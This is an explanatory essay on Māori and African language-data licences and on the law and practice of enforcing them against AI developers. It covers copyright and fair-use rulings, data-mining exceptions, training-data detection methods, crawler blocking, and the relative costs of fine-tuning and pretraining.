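Te Hiku calls itself the guardian of its data, not the owner, in keeping with *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. It has written custodial licences on that basis, with versions for its apps and its speech software. Organisations that want the data must agree to respect Māori values, keep to what contributors consented to and pass any benefits back to Māori.

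The most detailed terms cover the Papa Reo API. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program use another. In this case a developer sends in audio and gets text back, typically without receiving the model or the recordings that trained it. Kukutai lists the forbidden uses:

- surveillance
- tracking
- building Māori corpora, meaning large collections of text or speech
- mining Māori data
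- anything else inconsistent with the principles of Māori data sovereignty.

Without the ban on corpora, anyone with a good recogniser could transcribe years of Māori radio and get enough text to help train a language model, even if they never used Te Hiku's own data. Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License* likewise treats using the transcription service to build Māori datasets or language models as a direct violation. Taken literally, this would also stop another tribe from using the service to transcribe its own archive and train its own model, unless Te Hiku gave permission.

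Before using the API, users must sign a legally binding agreement not to use it for prohibited purposes. This makes the terms much easier to enforce than a notice on a website, because Te Hiku knows who its users are and can cut off anyone who breaks the agreement. The agreement does not bind people who never signed it.

The licences also cover what users send in. Under Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, Te Hiku remains the guardian of the tool, and users remain the guardians of the data they submit. Users can choose whether to let Te Hiku use that data to improve the service. The Rongo app processes recordings on the user's phone. If users choose to share them, Te Hiku Media becomes the guardian of the recordings, the pronunciation scores and the record of the user's progress.

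All this depends on the guardian. Te Hiku answers to the five Far North tribes through trustees who represent them, but the people who read sentences for the competition came from all over the country, so a contributor from Waikato has a guardian that other tribes control. Te Hiku also calls the licence a living document, and in the Kaituhi version it says the terms will "evolve as we see fit". This lets the station respond to uses nobody foresaw in 2018, when few people had thought about chatbots, but contributors have to trust the station's future leaders as well as its present ones.

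Guardianship also takes continuous work. Outside data scientists who join Te Hiku have to ask before trying anything new with the data, and the station has let some go because, according to its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, they "just want access to our data". Other communities can't copy the licence freely, because the text is under copyright and Te Hiku must approve each use. The Pulitzer Center article reported in 2022 that no other organisation had used the licence, though it had influenced some. Mozilla, for example, had begun exploring similar terms for Common Voice, a collection of donated speech that anyone could download for any purpose.

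### Licences with fixed rules

Te Hiku judges requests against tikanga, which requires people who know tikanga and have time to read requests. Some African groups have instead written rules that depend on who the user is and where they are. The table compares the main arrangements, including Traditional Knowledge labels, which are notices rather than licences.

| Terms | Who may use the material | What users owe |
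|---|---|---|
| Kaitiakitanga licence for the Papa Reo API | People who sign an agreement and whose purposes fit Māori custom | They must avoid the forbidden uses |
| Nwulite Obodo licence | Users in Africa and other developing countries on one set of terms, everyone else on another | Benefits shared according to the type of user, and adaptations shared within the region |
| Esethu licence | Researchers and African companies for free, other companies for a fee | Fees pay for more data in the language |
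| Creative Commons Attribution 4.0, used for Swivuriso | Anyone, for any purpose | Credit to the makers and a note of any changes |
| Traditional Knowledge labels | Anyone the holding institution admits | Nothing in law, though the label states the community's conditions |

*The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) sets out a licence for a small dataset of isiXhosa, one of South Africa's official languages. Research use is free under a standard non-commercial licence. Companies need a separate agreement and pay a fee, which the dataset's makers waive for African firms. The makers had some trouble defining an African firm, and settled on businesses registered and headquartered in an African country, plus businesses elsewhere whose largest shareholding is African. All proceeds must go towards new data in isiXhosa or, if the makers agree, another African language.

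The dataset contains ten hours of speech from eight paid speakers reading articles from a government magazine. Training an existing Meta speech model on it lowered the word error rate from 35.6% to 31.0% in a test on 40 minutes of speech from two people. Like the Nheengatu translation of Brazil's constitution, the recordings document a language but contain very little about what its speakers consider right.

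The assumptions Rajab and colleagues state don't support their projection that reinvested fees could expand the ten hours of speech to 893 within a year. They assume monthly income starts at 1% of the cost of making the dataset and grows by 20% each quarter. Over twelve months, this totals about 16% of the original cost (3 × (1 + 1.2 + 1.44 + 1.728) ≈ 16.1), which would pay for less than two more hours at the same price. To reach 893 hours, the makers would need far more paying customers or much cheaper recordings. The rule that fees must fund new data is sound, but there is no evidence yet that enough companies will pay them.

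The Nwulite Obodo licence also favours users in Africa and other developing countries, but it requires more than money. Anyone who adapts the data has to share the adaptation within the region, so local developers could use a dataset that a foreign company had cleaned up or extended.

Such licences, though restrictive, can also encourage the release of data that would otherwise stay unpublished. Rajab and colleagues mention an earlier project that collected more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a dialect of Oshiwambo, with English translations. Its organisers never published the sentences, because they could not find an African-centred licence that would benefit the people who had written them.

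### The case for open data

Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues (2025) chose an open licence for *Swivuriso*, a much larger collection of about 3,000 hours of speech from 2,353 people in seven South African languages. A grant from the Gates Foundation and a gift from Meta paid for the collection. Anyone may copy, change or sell it as long as they credit the makers.

Their main argument is that researchers in poorer countries often struggle to get restricted data. A student in Pretoria can download an open dataset and start work the same day, but to use a custodial one, the student has to explain the project and wait for a guardian who may be overwhelmed. Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) warns that the station is a small team that cannot respond to every request, and that it gives priority to Indigenous communities and those who support them. That is a fair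 way to ration its time, but it means other researchers have to wait longer.

Supporters of restrictions reply that open data are not equally useful to everyone. Rajab and colleagues argue that open licences assume users have roughly equal means, whereas a company with a data centre can do far more with 3,000 hours of speech than the student can. Te Hiku gives the same reason for keeping its data closed, arguing that most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from open technology, so releasing everything would mainly help people who already have those resources.

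Both arguments can be right, because one is about the student and the other about the company. The Nwulite Obodo and Esethu licences try to help the student without subsidising the company. The two sides also overlap. Vukosi Marivate, who led Swivuriso, co-wrote both papers and co-founded Lelapa AI, one of the companies behind the Esethu licence. Marivate and colleagues concede that standard open licences can undermine community ownership and do little to protect Indigenous knowledge. They published the data with a statement restricting uses such as voice cloning, but that statement is hard to reconcile with a licence that permits any purpose.

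Te Hiku still uses open-source software. It built its recogniser with tools from Mozilla and Nvidia, and Keegan and Eng also used open-source tools for the Waikato voice. Mahelona advises other communities to embrace open software and hardware but keep their data off "free" platforms such as YouTube and Facebook. The distinction makes sense because the software, unlike the data, contains no recordings of people's relatives. However, Te Hiku's method works only as long as others keep releasing their tools for free.

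An open dataset can also reduce the commercial value of a restricted one in the same language. Swivuriso includes 504 hours of isiXhosa, about fifty times as much as the Esethu dataset. A foreign company can train on those hours for free instead of paying the Esethu fee, and it would probably get a better model. When Marivate and colleagues trained a recogniser on isiXhosa, its word error rate fell from about 40% with 50 hours of speech to 24% with 250. A custodial licence has commercial value only if the community controls most of the good data in its language. A tribe may have that control over data in its own dialect, but no community has it over a language like isiXhosa, which has eight million native speakers.

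How much a community loses by sharing also depends on the material. A recording of someone reading a magazine article reveals little beyond the speaker's voice, while an elder's life story may be private or sacred. Data about norms could be more sensitive than either. To train a chatbot not to tell certain stories, a tribe might have to list those stories and who may hear them, and the list could reveal what it was meant to protect. A community might reasonably publish its speech data and keep its data about norms private.

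### When someone else holds the data

A licence is most useful to a community that holds its own data, but museums, libraries and government agencies hold a great deal of Indigenous material. For these collections, the organisation Local Contexts runs a system of digital tags called Traditional Knowledge labels, which communities use to state where an item came from and how people should treat it. The Passamaquoddy, a tribe in northeastern North America, have labelled wax cylinder recordings from 1890 in the Library of Congress. Related labels cover research data on plants, animals and DNA, and three Māori tribes have applied them to a national biodiversity database.

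The labels are not legally enforceable. Kukutai argues that they still let communities assert their rights and give well-intentioned institutions and researchers practical guidance. This may be enough for a national library, which has a reputation to protect and staff who read labels, but the labels offer little protection against someone copying the whole collection by machine.

Many of these efforts draw on one of two sets of principles. The CARE principles, from the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The OCAP principles, which First Nations in Canada developed, are ownership, control, access and possession. Neither set is a licence, although a community could write either into a contract. Possession, which means physically holding the data, depends least on the good faith of outsiders.

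Several Māori groups are working to keep their data in their own possession. Āhau, a Māori technology company, makes an app in which families record their ancestry, which many Māori regard as sacred. The app encrypts the records on the family's devices or on a computer owned by their kinship group, and the company keeps no copy that it could sell or lose. *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty* (Mathieson, 2026) describes Te Pā Tūwatawata, a storage network for Māori organisations that is independent of the government's systems. Te Hiku already trains its models on eight Nvidia processors in its own building, and Jones hopes to see a network of small, Indigenous-owned computing centres running on renewable energy.

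New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty, and its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy rights. Kukutai therefore concludes that Māori communities themselves may be the best defence against misuse.

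## Whether a licence can be enforced against scrapers

OpenAI used Māori speech in roughly the way Te Hiku's licences forbid when it built Whisper, an open-weight speech recogniser released in September 2022. It trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. OpenAI's paper on the model listed about 1,400 of those hours as Māori and about 340 as Hawaiian, but did not name the websites or broadcasters they came from. Some of the audio listed under those two languages was probably in others, because OpenAI found that its software had mislabelled a great deal of English as Welsh.

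Te Hiku's staff replied in January 2023 with an essay, *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*. They asked where OpenAI had got Indigenous speech, and who had given it access and the right to build a model from that speech and release it to everyone. The station criticised OpenAI publicly and kept working on its own models, but did not sue. It could not tell from OpenAI's paper whether its own recordings were among the 1,400 hours.

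A community that sued over such copying would need a legal right in the recordings. It would also have to overcome any exception that allows the copying, prove that the company used its material, and pay for a case against one of the richest companies in the world.

### Who owns a right in the recordings

Copyright covers a particular expression, such as a text, a song or a sound recording, and lets the owner stop others from copying it. In New Zealand, the copyright in a sound recording normally belongs to whoever arranged for it to be made. A radio station that recorded elders in its own studio is therefore in a fairly good position to act against scrapers, since training a speech model on the recordings requires copying the audio files.

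A licence is harder to enforce for recordings that people make at home on their phones. One contributor remembered Te Hiku promising that people would still own their audio. But courts in New Zealand and the United States generally allow only a copyright owner or an exclusive licensee to sue for infringement. If the 2,500 people who entered Te Hiku's competition kept their copyright and gave the station only non-exclusive permission to use the recordings, the station might not be able to sue. A guardian can avoid this problem by asking each contributor for an exclusive licence, which lets contributors keep ownership.

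Copyright doesn't cover the knowledge in a recording. A story that has passed through ten generations has no identifiable author, and any copyright in it would have expired long ago, since copyright usually ends 50 or 70 years after the author's death. Copyright never protects facts, ideas or customs. If a company paid someone to listen to an elder's account of a ceremony and describe it in new words, the tribe would have no copyright claim, even if the ceremony was sacred.

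An Australian judge came close to recognising a collective right in 1998. An importer had printed fabric with a painting by John Bulun Bulun that showed a waterhole sacred to the Ganalbingu people. The judge held that the artist owed the Ganalbingu a duty to protect the work from misuse, and that they might have sued in their own name if the artist had failed to act. He refused, however, to treat them as co-owners of the copyright. The ruling gives a community some protection, but only where one of its members owns a copyright.

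In 2011 New Zealand's Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the Crown, recommended new legal protection for Māori knowledge and a commission to hear complaints about its misuse. Parliament has not created the commission. In 2014 it passed a law requiring certain public and commercial uses of one haka, Ka Mate, to credit its composer, the Ngāti Toa chief Te Rauparaha. The tribe can insist on the credit but can't forbid the use. In 2024 countries adopted a treaty on traditional knowledge at the World Intellectual Property Organization, but it deals with patents, so it doesn't help with AI training either.

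Data about norms may have the weakest copyright protection. A rule such as "do not contradict an elder in public" is an idea, which copyright does not protect, and a record that members preferred one answer to another contains hardly any expression. A large set of such records might be protected as a compilation if somebody used judgement in selecting them, but a company could still copy individual records from it.

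Copyright is more likely to protect written explanations than votes, because the standard for originality is low. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, wrote for the Third Circuit, a US federal appeals court, that copyright covers the headnotes in Westlaw, a legal database. A headnote is an editor's short summary of one point in a court opinion, and Westlaw's editors generally follow the court's own words. If these summaries are original enough, an elder's paragraph on why an answer is wrong very probably is too. Collecting reasons as well as votes will improve a community's training data and strengthen its claim to own that data.

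### Whether the licence binds someone who never signed it

A copyright licence gives permission to use a work. A company that scrapes material without ever seeing its Kaitiakitanga licence has copied without permission. This infringes copyright, largely regardless of the licence's terms, unless a legal exception applies. If one does, the company needs no permission and the licence is irrelevant. Terms that go beyond copyright, such as respecting Māori values or passing benefits back to Māori, bind only those who agreed to them.

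Agreement usually requires an act, such as signing a form or ticking a box. American courts often enforce terms that a user had to accept before continuing, but are much less likely to enforce terms that are only linked at the bottom of a page. In 2024 a federal judge in California rejected Meta's contract claim against Bright Data, a company that collects web data. The judge found that Meta's terms did not forbid copying public pages without logging in.

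Even a clear agreement can be unenforceable in the United States if it duplicates copyright protection. Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics, had terms forbidding visitors to copy its transcriptions. To catch copiers, it hid a pattern of straight and curly apostrophes in the lyrics, and the pattern turned up in Google's search results. But songwriters and their publishers own the lyrics, so Genius could sue only over its terms. In 2022 the federal appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal of the case, because federal copyright law overrides a state contract claim that is really about copying. Some other American courts are readier to enforce such contracts. A tribe that publishes out-of-copyright songs under strict terms of use could likewise prove that a scraper copied them and still have no valid claim.

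A community can sometimes bring a claim against an outsider who never signed its licence, for causing someone who did sign to break it. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, sued the company ROSS Intelligence for interfering with a contract as well as for infringement, as Montgomery-Reeves records, although the appeal dealt only with copyright. An interference claim might work if an AI company persuaded a licensed researcher to hand over a closed archive. It would be much less useful if the researcher had leaked the files and the company had found them online, because the company must have known about the agreement.

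### Fair use in the United States

American law often governs these disputes, because many of the largest developers are American and copy their data in the United States. Its main exception to copyright is fair use. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. Under the first factor, a use with a new purpose or character counts as transformative, which makes it more likely to be fair.

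The first major ruling on a chatbot came in June 2025 in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by three writers over their books. *Novel Ruling Offers Framework for 'Fair Use' of Copyrighted Material* (Winters and Mechling, 2025) reports that Judge William Alsup called the training "quintessentially transformative" but would not excuse the company's use of pirated copies. Anthropic had also bought printed books, scanned them and discarded the paper, which Alsup found fair. The ruling therefore depended largely on how the company had got each copy. A developer that trains on recordings a radio station streams to the public can claim lawful access, so *Bartz* would help a community more if the files came from a leaked or stolen archive.

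Two days later another judge in the same federal district, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, for a different reason. Chhabria thought that training on copyrighted books without permission would often be illegal, because a model can flood the market with text that competes with them. The thirteen authors lost because they had produced no good evidence of this harm. A language community might find such evidence more easily than a novelist writing in English, because a few thousand machine-written children's stories in a small language could swamp the few its speakers have published. The ruling on fair use left open a separate claim that Meta had shared pirated files while downloading them.

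Both judges refused to count the licence fees the companies would otherwise have paid. Chhabria considered counting them circular, since every unauthorised copier avoids paying for permission. Alsup held that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to control a market for licensing their books as training data. IPWatchdog's *Copyright and AI Collide* (2025) points out that neither decision binds other courts.

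*Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, decided on 29 September 2026, was the first ruling by a US appeals court on fair use in AI training. Ross's product answered lawyers' questions with passages from about ten million court opinions, which are free for anyone to copy. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to teach the product which passages fit which questions. Each memo contained a question and several passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes. A lower court compared 2,830 headnotes with the matching questions and found that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying of 2,243 of them.

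Montgomery-Reeves treated this as "an ordinary copyright case" because Ross had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose and hoped to compete directly with Westlaw. Ross argued that its customers never saw the headnotes. The court replied that training was an intermediate step in building a rival service, and called the use "minimally transformative at best", according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026).

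The court also counted harm to the market for training data, which the two California judges had refused to do. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) quotes the court's finding that the market for licensing headnotes to train AI "is rapidly developing". Thomson Reuters had used the headnotes to train its own products, and the court did not require it to have licensed them to anyone else. The lower court had ruled in 2025 that a potential market for such data was enough (Ballard Spahr, 2025).

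This reasoning could help a community that sells access to its data or uses that data in its own tools. The makers of the Esethu dataset can point to a fee that a scraper did not pay. Te Hiku runs a Māori transcription service, and a company that trained a Māori speech recogniser on Te Hiku's recordings would be building a direct competitor. A tribe that acts as a guardian of its data and refuses all AI use on principle would have more trouble showing economic harm than a commercial publisher would, although some American courts have protected an owner's right to enter a market later.

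Commentators disagree about how far the decision reaches. Montgomery-Reeves noted that Ross's system was "not a generative AI", since it only returned existing passages. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, a group of rights holders, Madigan (2026) still expects the decision to matter for chatbots. Authors Alliance, in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), argues that the court damaged fair use and misapplied merger, the doctrine that denies protection when there are very few ways to express an idea. Law360 reports in *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* that copyright lawyers expect the ruling's reach to be tested almost immediately.

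The narrower reading seems safer for now. The court relied heavily on direct competition, and a general chatbot does not replace a tribal archive the way Ross's product was meant to replace Westlaw. The decision binds federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, but authors and publishers have brought many of their AI cases in California and New York. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that, as of 5 November 2026, American courts had not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work.

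### Data-mining exceptions in other countries

Other countries have written more specific exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. These exceptions differ most on whether an owner can opt out.

| Place and user | Is there an exception? | Can the owner forbid the copying? |
|---|---|---|
| European Union, research and heritage institutions | Yes, for scientific research with lawful access | No, contract terms to the contrary have no effect |
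| European Union, everyone else | Yes, for any purpose with lawful access | Yes, by expressly reserving the right |
| United Kingdom | Yes, for non-commercial research with lawful access | Not for that research |
| Singapore | Yes, for any purpose with lawful access | No, contract terms to the contrary are void |
| New Zealand | No general one for mining | Yes, subject to narrow exceptions such as research or private study |

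The European opt-out requires owners to reserve their rights themselves. Under the directive, the proper way to do this for online material is by machine-readable means, so a carefully written licence on a web page may not be enough. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit that had copied his picture while building a dataset for training image models. The agency that displayed the picture forbade automated copying in its terms, but in December 2025 Hamburg's higher regional court rejected his claim, partly because he had not shown that software in 2021 could act on a ban written in ordinary prose. The court also held that the research exception covered LAION, even though companies could use the dataset afterwards.

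The EU's AI Act requires firms that offer a general-purpose model in the EU to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs, and the Act's preamble extends this duty to firms that train elsewhere. The European Commission enforces the duty. A Māori radio station can reserve its rights and complain if a company ignores them, but the Act doesn't give it a claim for damages.

Singapore's law is the worst for a custodial licence. Its Copyright Act 2021 lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for computational data analysis, including commercial analysis, and voids contract terms that take this right away. Getting round a paywall doesn't count as lawful access. A community can refuse a company access to its archive, but if it lets the company listen to the recordings, it can't forbid the company to analyse them. The ban on mining Māori data in Te Hiku's licence is the kind of term that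 this law overrides.

New Zealand's law is much more favourable to rights holders. It has no broad equivalent of fair use, and a company training a commercial model would struggle to defend its copying as research or private study. But a country's copyright law generally covers only copying done in that country. If a company downloads recordings from Kaitāia to a data centre in Virginia, American law probably governs the copying that matters most.

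In London, the picture agency Getty Images dropped its claim over the training of Stability AI's image model because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court then held that the model was not an infringing copy, since it didn't store Getty's pictures. A week later a court in Munich found that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. If other courts follow the Munich ruling, a community could sue wherever a company offers the model, but only over material the community can get the model to reproduce. A speech recogniser like Whisper outputs text and would rarely reproduce a recognisable part of somebody's recording.

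### Proving that a company used the data

The best evidence of scraping usually comes from the company itself. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, which is how writers learned the details of Anthropic's and Meta's book collections. But a judge may dismiss a community's case before that stage if it is built on suspicion. The EU now requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but the official template asks larger companies to name only the top tenth of the web domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content. A small language community's site could easily fall outside that tenth.

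A community can prepare evidence of copying by adding a random string of characters to its documents before publishing them. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) describe such a test in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*. The owner generates, say, 1,000 random strings, adds one chosen at random to the documents, and keeps the other 999 secret. Later the owner measures the probability a suspect model assigns to each string. If the model was not trained on the documents, the published string has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking as the most probable. If it does rank first, the owner has strong evidence of copying, with a known risk of a false alarm.

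It is hard to get a model to memorise a decoy. In the same study, random strings already in the training data of BLOOM, a large open model, became reliably detectable only when they occurred at least 90 times. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with made-up sentences on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Repeating medium-length sentences 100 times did not make them detectable. When longer ones were repeated 1,000 times, a test given one decoy from the training data and one that was never in it would identify the first about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger models tend to memorise more, which helps the owner, but developers often delete repeated text before training, which would remove the decoys too.

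Decoys can also harm the community. Invented sentences in a collection of a few thousand real ones could mislead a learner or degrade a legitimate model, and a fake line in a sacred chant might be offensive whatever its purpose. The guardian would have to keep a clean copy for its own use and put decoys only where they do no harm.

Without decoys, the owner has to rely on traces that ordinary training leaves. A model usually gives slightly higher probability to text it has seen, and a membership inference test uses this to try to infer whether a particular document was in the training data. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran such tests on models whose training data are public and found that in most settings they barely beat chance. Earlier tests had looked better partly because they compared old documents with new ones,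 so they could succeed by detecting a document's age.

Testing a whole dataset works better, because many weak signals add up. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compared documents that a model had trained on with documents from the same source that it had not. The method correctly identified the training data in every collection tested and raised no false alarms, using a threshold that allows a false alarm one time in ten. That threshold is lenient for a courtroom, because an archive that used it to test ten innocent companies' models would wrongly accuse one of them on average.

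The method also needs documents that the owner held back from publication and that closely match the published ones. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024), Zhang, Das and colleagues object that a close match is hard to guarantee. If the published recordings are older than the held-back ones, or come from a different dialect, a model might react differently to the two sets without having trained on either. Nobody can then say how often the test would accuse an innocent company. Zhang and colleagues do accept decoys that the owner chose at random, because the owner can then calculate the error rate. A guardian could get a similar benefit by choosing at random which recordings to publish, as long as it does this before anyone scrapes the site.

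All these experiments used text models. A community with recordings would need versions of these methods that work on speech. Many of them would also require the model's probabilities, which open weights provide and commercial chatbots usually don't. When given silence, OpenAI's speech model Whisper sometimes writes a credit to the volunteer subtitlers of Amara, a captioning site, which suggests that it learned from captioned videos. That indicates a type of source, but it is far from proof that OpenAI copied a particular station's archive.

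### What a community could win, and what it would cost

On 20 July 2026 a judge gave final approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of *Bartz*, the largest known in a US copyright case, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). It covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of them, AP (2026) reports. Only books with an ISBN or Amazon number and a timely registration at the US Copyright Office were eligible.

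In the United States, an owner who registered a work in time can ask for statutory damages, which a court sets without proof of loss. They range from $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringer acted wilfully. An owner who did not register in time has to prove actual losses or the infringer's profits, which is hard for a community that never meant to sell the work. Registering normally means depositing a copy with the government, which a tribe that guards sacred material may not want to do.

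The law also counts a compilation as one work, so a court could make a single award of at most $150,000 for a published dataset of 200,000 recordings. A lawyer working for a third of that would earn at most $50,000 for a case that could last years. The plaintiffs' lawyers in *Bartz* received roughly $101.5 million, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*, but they represented the owners of hundreds of thousands of books. The United States has a much cheaper small-claims board for copyright disputes worth up to $30,000, but the defendant can refuse to take part.

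A long case can be too expensive for the poorer side. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020 and that Ross closed its product the next year because of the legal costs. The appeal ended more than five years later. The data's owner was the richer party in that case, but a tribe suing OpenAI would be the poorer one. It would also need to sue quickly, because an American copyright claim expires after three years, which most courts count from when the owner discovered the infringement or should have done. Te Hiku was writing publicly about Whisper in January 2023, so a court might well treat a suit over the original training as too late.

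A community may want a model withdrawn or retrained more than it wants money. Mills notes that the *Bartz* settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files but not to withdraw or retrain a model. American regulators have sometimes gone further. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app that had misled its users about face recognition, delete the models it had built from their pictures. That remedy fits a community's complaint much better than a payment, but the Commission chooses its own cases, and it brought this one to protect consumers, not copyright owners.

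### Keeping crawlers out

Because a lawsuit is so expensive, a community gains more from preventing copying than from suing over it. The usual first step is robots.txt, a small file that lists which pages on a website each crawler, or automated visitor, should avoid. Compliance is voluntary. Under the technical standard, these rules are not a form of access authorization, and the file does not block a crawler that ignores them.

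In *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) changed the robots.txt rules on their university's websites over 40 days and watched 130 crawlers that identified themselves. Crawlers were less likely to obey stricter rules, and some types, including those that fetch pages for AI search, rarely checked the file at all. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that most crawlers collecting training data for large companies did obey robots.txt, with ByteDance's Bytespider a notable exception. TollBit, a company that sells websites a way to charge AI crawlers, reported that about 13% of AI bot requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% two quarters before. TollBit profits from concern about scraping, and its figures cover only its customers' sites.

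These numbers can overstate how well robots.txt protects an archive, because a community loses control of its recordings if even one crawler ignores the file and copies them. Crawlers can also hide who they are. In 2025 the internet company Cloudflare set up new websites that no search engine listed, blocked all crawlers in robots.txt, and then asked the AI search engine Perplexity about the sites. Perplexity answered with details from the pages. Cloudflare accused it of using disguised crawlers, which Perplexity disputed.

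A crawler that ignores robots.txt may not be breaking the law, either. American law forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. The publisher Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI had done this by ignoring robots.txt, but a federal judge in New York dismissed that claim in December 2025, reasoning that the file is a request to keep out and does not control access. Mills reports that Canadian news publishers made a similar claim against Anthropic in October 2026, accusing the company of getting round technical protections as well as breaching their terms. In the EU, however, robots.txt is one of the clearest ways to reserve rights against data mining, so it is worth having even if some crawlers ignore it.

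A login is a real barrier to scrapers. As with Te Hiku's API, users have to accept the terms before they get access, and the community can cut off anyone who breaks them. Someone who bypasses the login may also be liable for doing so. The community can limit how much each user downloads and put a different decoy in each user's copy, so that it can trace a leaked file to the person who leaked it.

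Gating can keep out the people an archive is meant to serve. Te Hiku put its recordings online so that people who had moved away could hear their elders, and every extra step will lose some of them. An online forum has a similar problem, since new members usually find it by reading public threads. One compromise is to let anyone listen to a recording but give transcripts and bulk downloads only to approved users. A determined company could still record the streams and transcribe them with a speech recogniser. The New York Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI had used Whisper to transcribe more than a million hours of YouTube videos to train a language model.

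### Licences on released weights

A community that has trained its own model faces the question of enforcement again when it decides whether to release the weights. It might attach a custodial licence that forbids surveillance or requires the community's consent for commercial use, but Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025) that many such terms are hard to enforce.

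Their argument starts from copyright, which in American law protects only works with a human author. People choose the training data and write the training program, but a computer calculates the weights, so there may be no copyright in them to license. The same applies to most of a model's outputs. Without copyright, the owner has to rely on a contract, which binds only the person who accepted it. If that person posts the weights elsewhere, a stranger who downloads them hasn't agreed to the contract. An American court may also find that copyright law overrides the contract, as happened to Genius. Laws against hacking and against circumventing access controls are little help once the owner has put the files online for anyone to download.

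Henderson and Lemley add that, apart from suspending some accounts, model makers had not tried to enforce such terms in court, although users break them regularly. They think this is mostly good, because terms that forbid people to build competing models restrict competition, and broad conditions can discourage honest research. They would prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI are harmful. That is reasonable for bans on disinformation, which concern everybody, but it is less helpful to a tribe that wants a rule about its own stories and is unlikely to get a legislature to write one.

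Supporters of restrictive licences can reply that a contract still binds those who sign it, who are often the users who matter most. A university or large company has lawyers and will avoid a model with doubtful permissions, and a website that hosts models need not wait for a court before removing copies that break the terms. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) counted about 40,000 software and model repositories with licences that restrict harmful uses. Many developers therefore think such terms are worth having, but the count does not measure whether users obey them.

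The argument is also weaker outside the United States. New Zealand and the United Kingdom recognise copyright in some computer-generated works and give it to the person who made the arrangements for creating them. A court in either country might extend this to weights, though that is far from certain. The rule that federal copyright law displaces contract claims under state law also applies only in the United States. If Te Hiku sued a New Zealand developer for using its transcription service to build a Māori corpus, it could rely on a signed agreement and would not face that rule. The same claim against an American company in an American court would face most of Henderson and Lemley's objections.

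The safest way to restrict a model is therefore to keep its weights private, as Te Hiku and Keegan do. Unreleased weights can also qualify as a trade secret if the owner takes reasonable steps to protect them. But somebody has to run the machines and approve the users. A member who wants to use the model at home, or keep it working after the funding ends, depends on whoever holds the only copy.

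## What a community takes over from a base model trained elsewhere

A community that keeps its fine-tuned weights private has usually built them from weights somebody else trained. In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) argues that a fine-tuned model gets its most important properties from its base: how it divides text into tokens, what it knows, its leanings, anything hidden in the weights, and its licence. Fine-tuning may shift the leanings somewhat but leaves most of the rest in place. The community also depends on the base model's maker for the next version.

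### Why communities do not pretrain

Apertus, a pair of models from Swiss public institutions, shows roughly what pretraining takes, because its makers published nearly everything about it. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes training models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text, using up to 4,096 processors at once.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. The smaller model therefore needs about 7.2 × 10²³ operations (6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion). A data-centre processor that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 500,000 hours, or 57 years, so developers run thousands of them side by side. If renting one costs $2.50 an hour, training the smaller model costs about $1.2 million and the larger one about $11 million. These rough figures leave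 out salaries, failed runs and data preparation.

Fine-tuning the same 8-billion-parameter model is about a million times cheaper. A community that trained three times on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each would process 15 million tokens instead of 15 trillion, which would take about half an hour on the same processor. Even if it took ten times as long, it would cost under $15. For *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development*, the Waikato researchers fitted a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model onto a consumer graphics card by storing each weight in four bits. Running the model then took 5 to 6 gigabytes of graphics memory, and training it took 13 to 14. The main expense in fine-tuning is the time of the people who write and check the examples.

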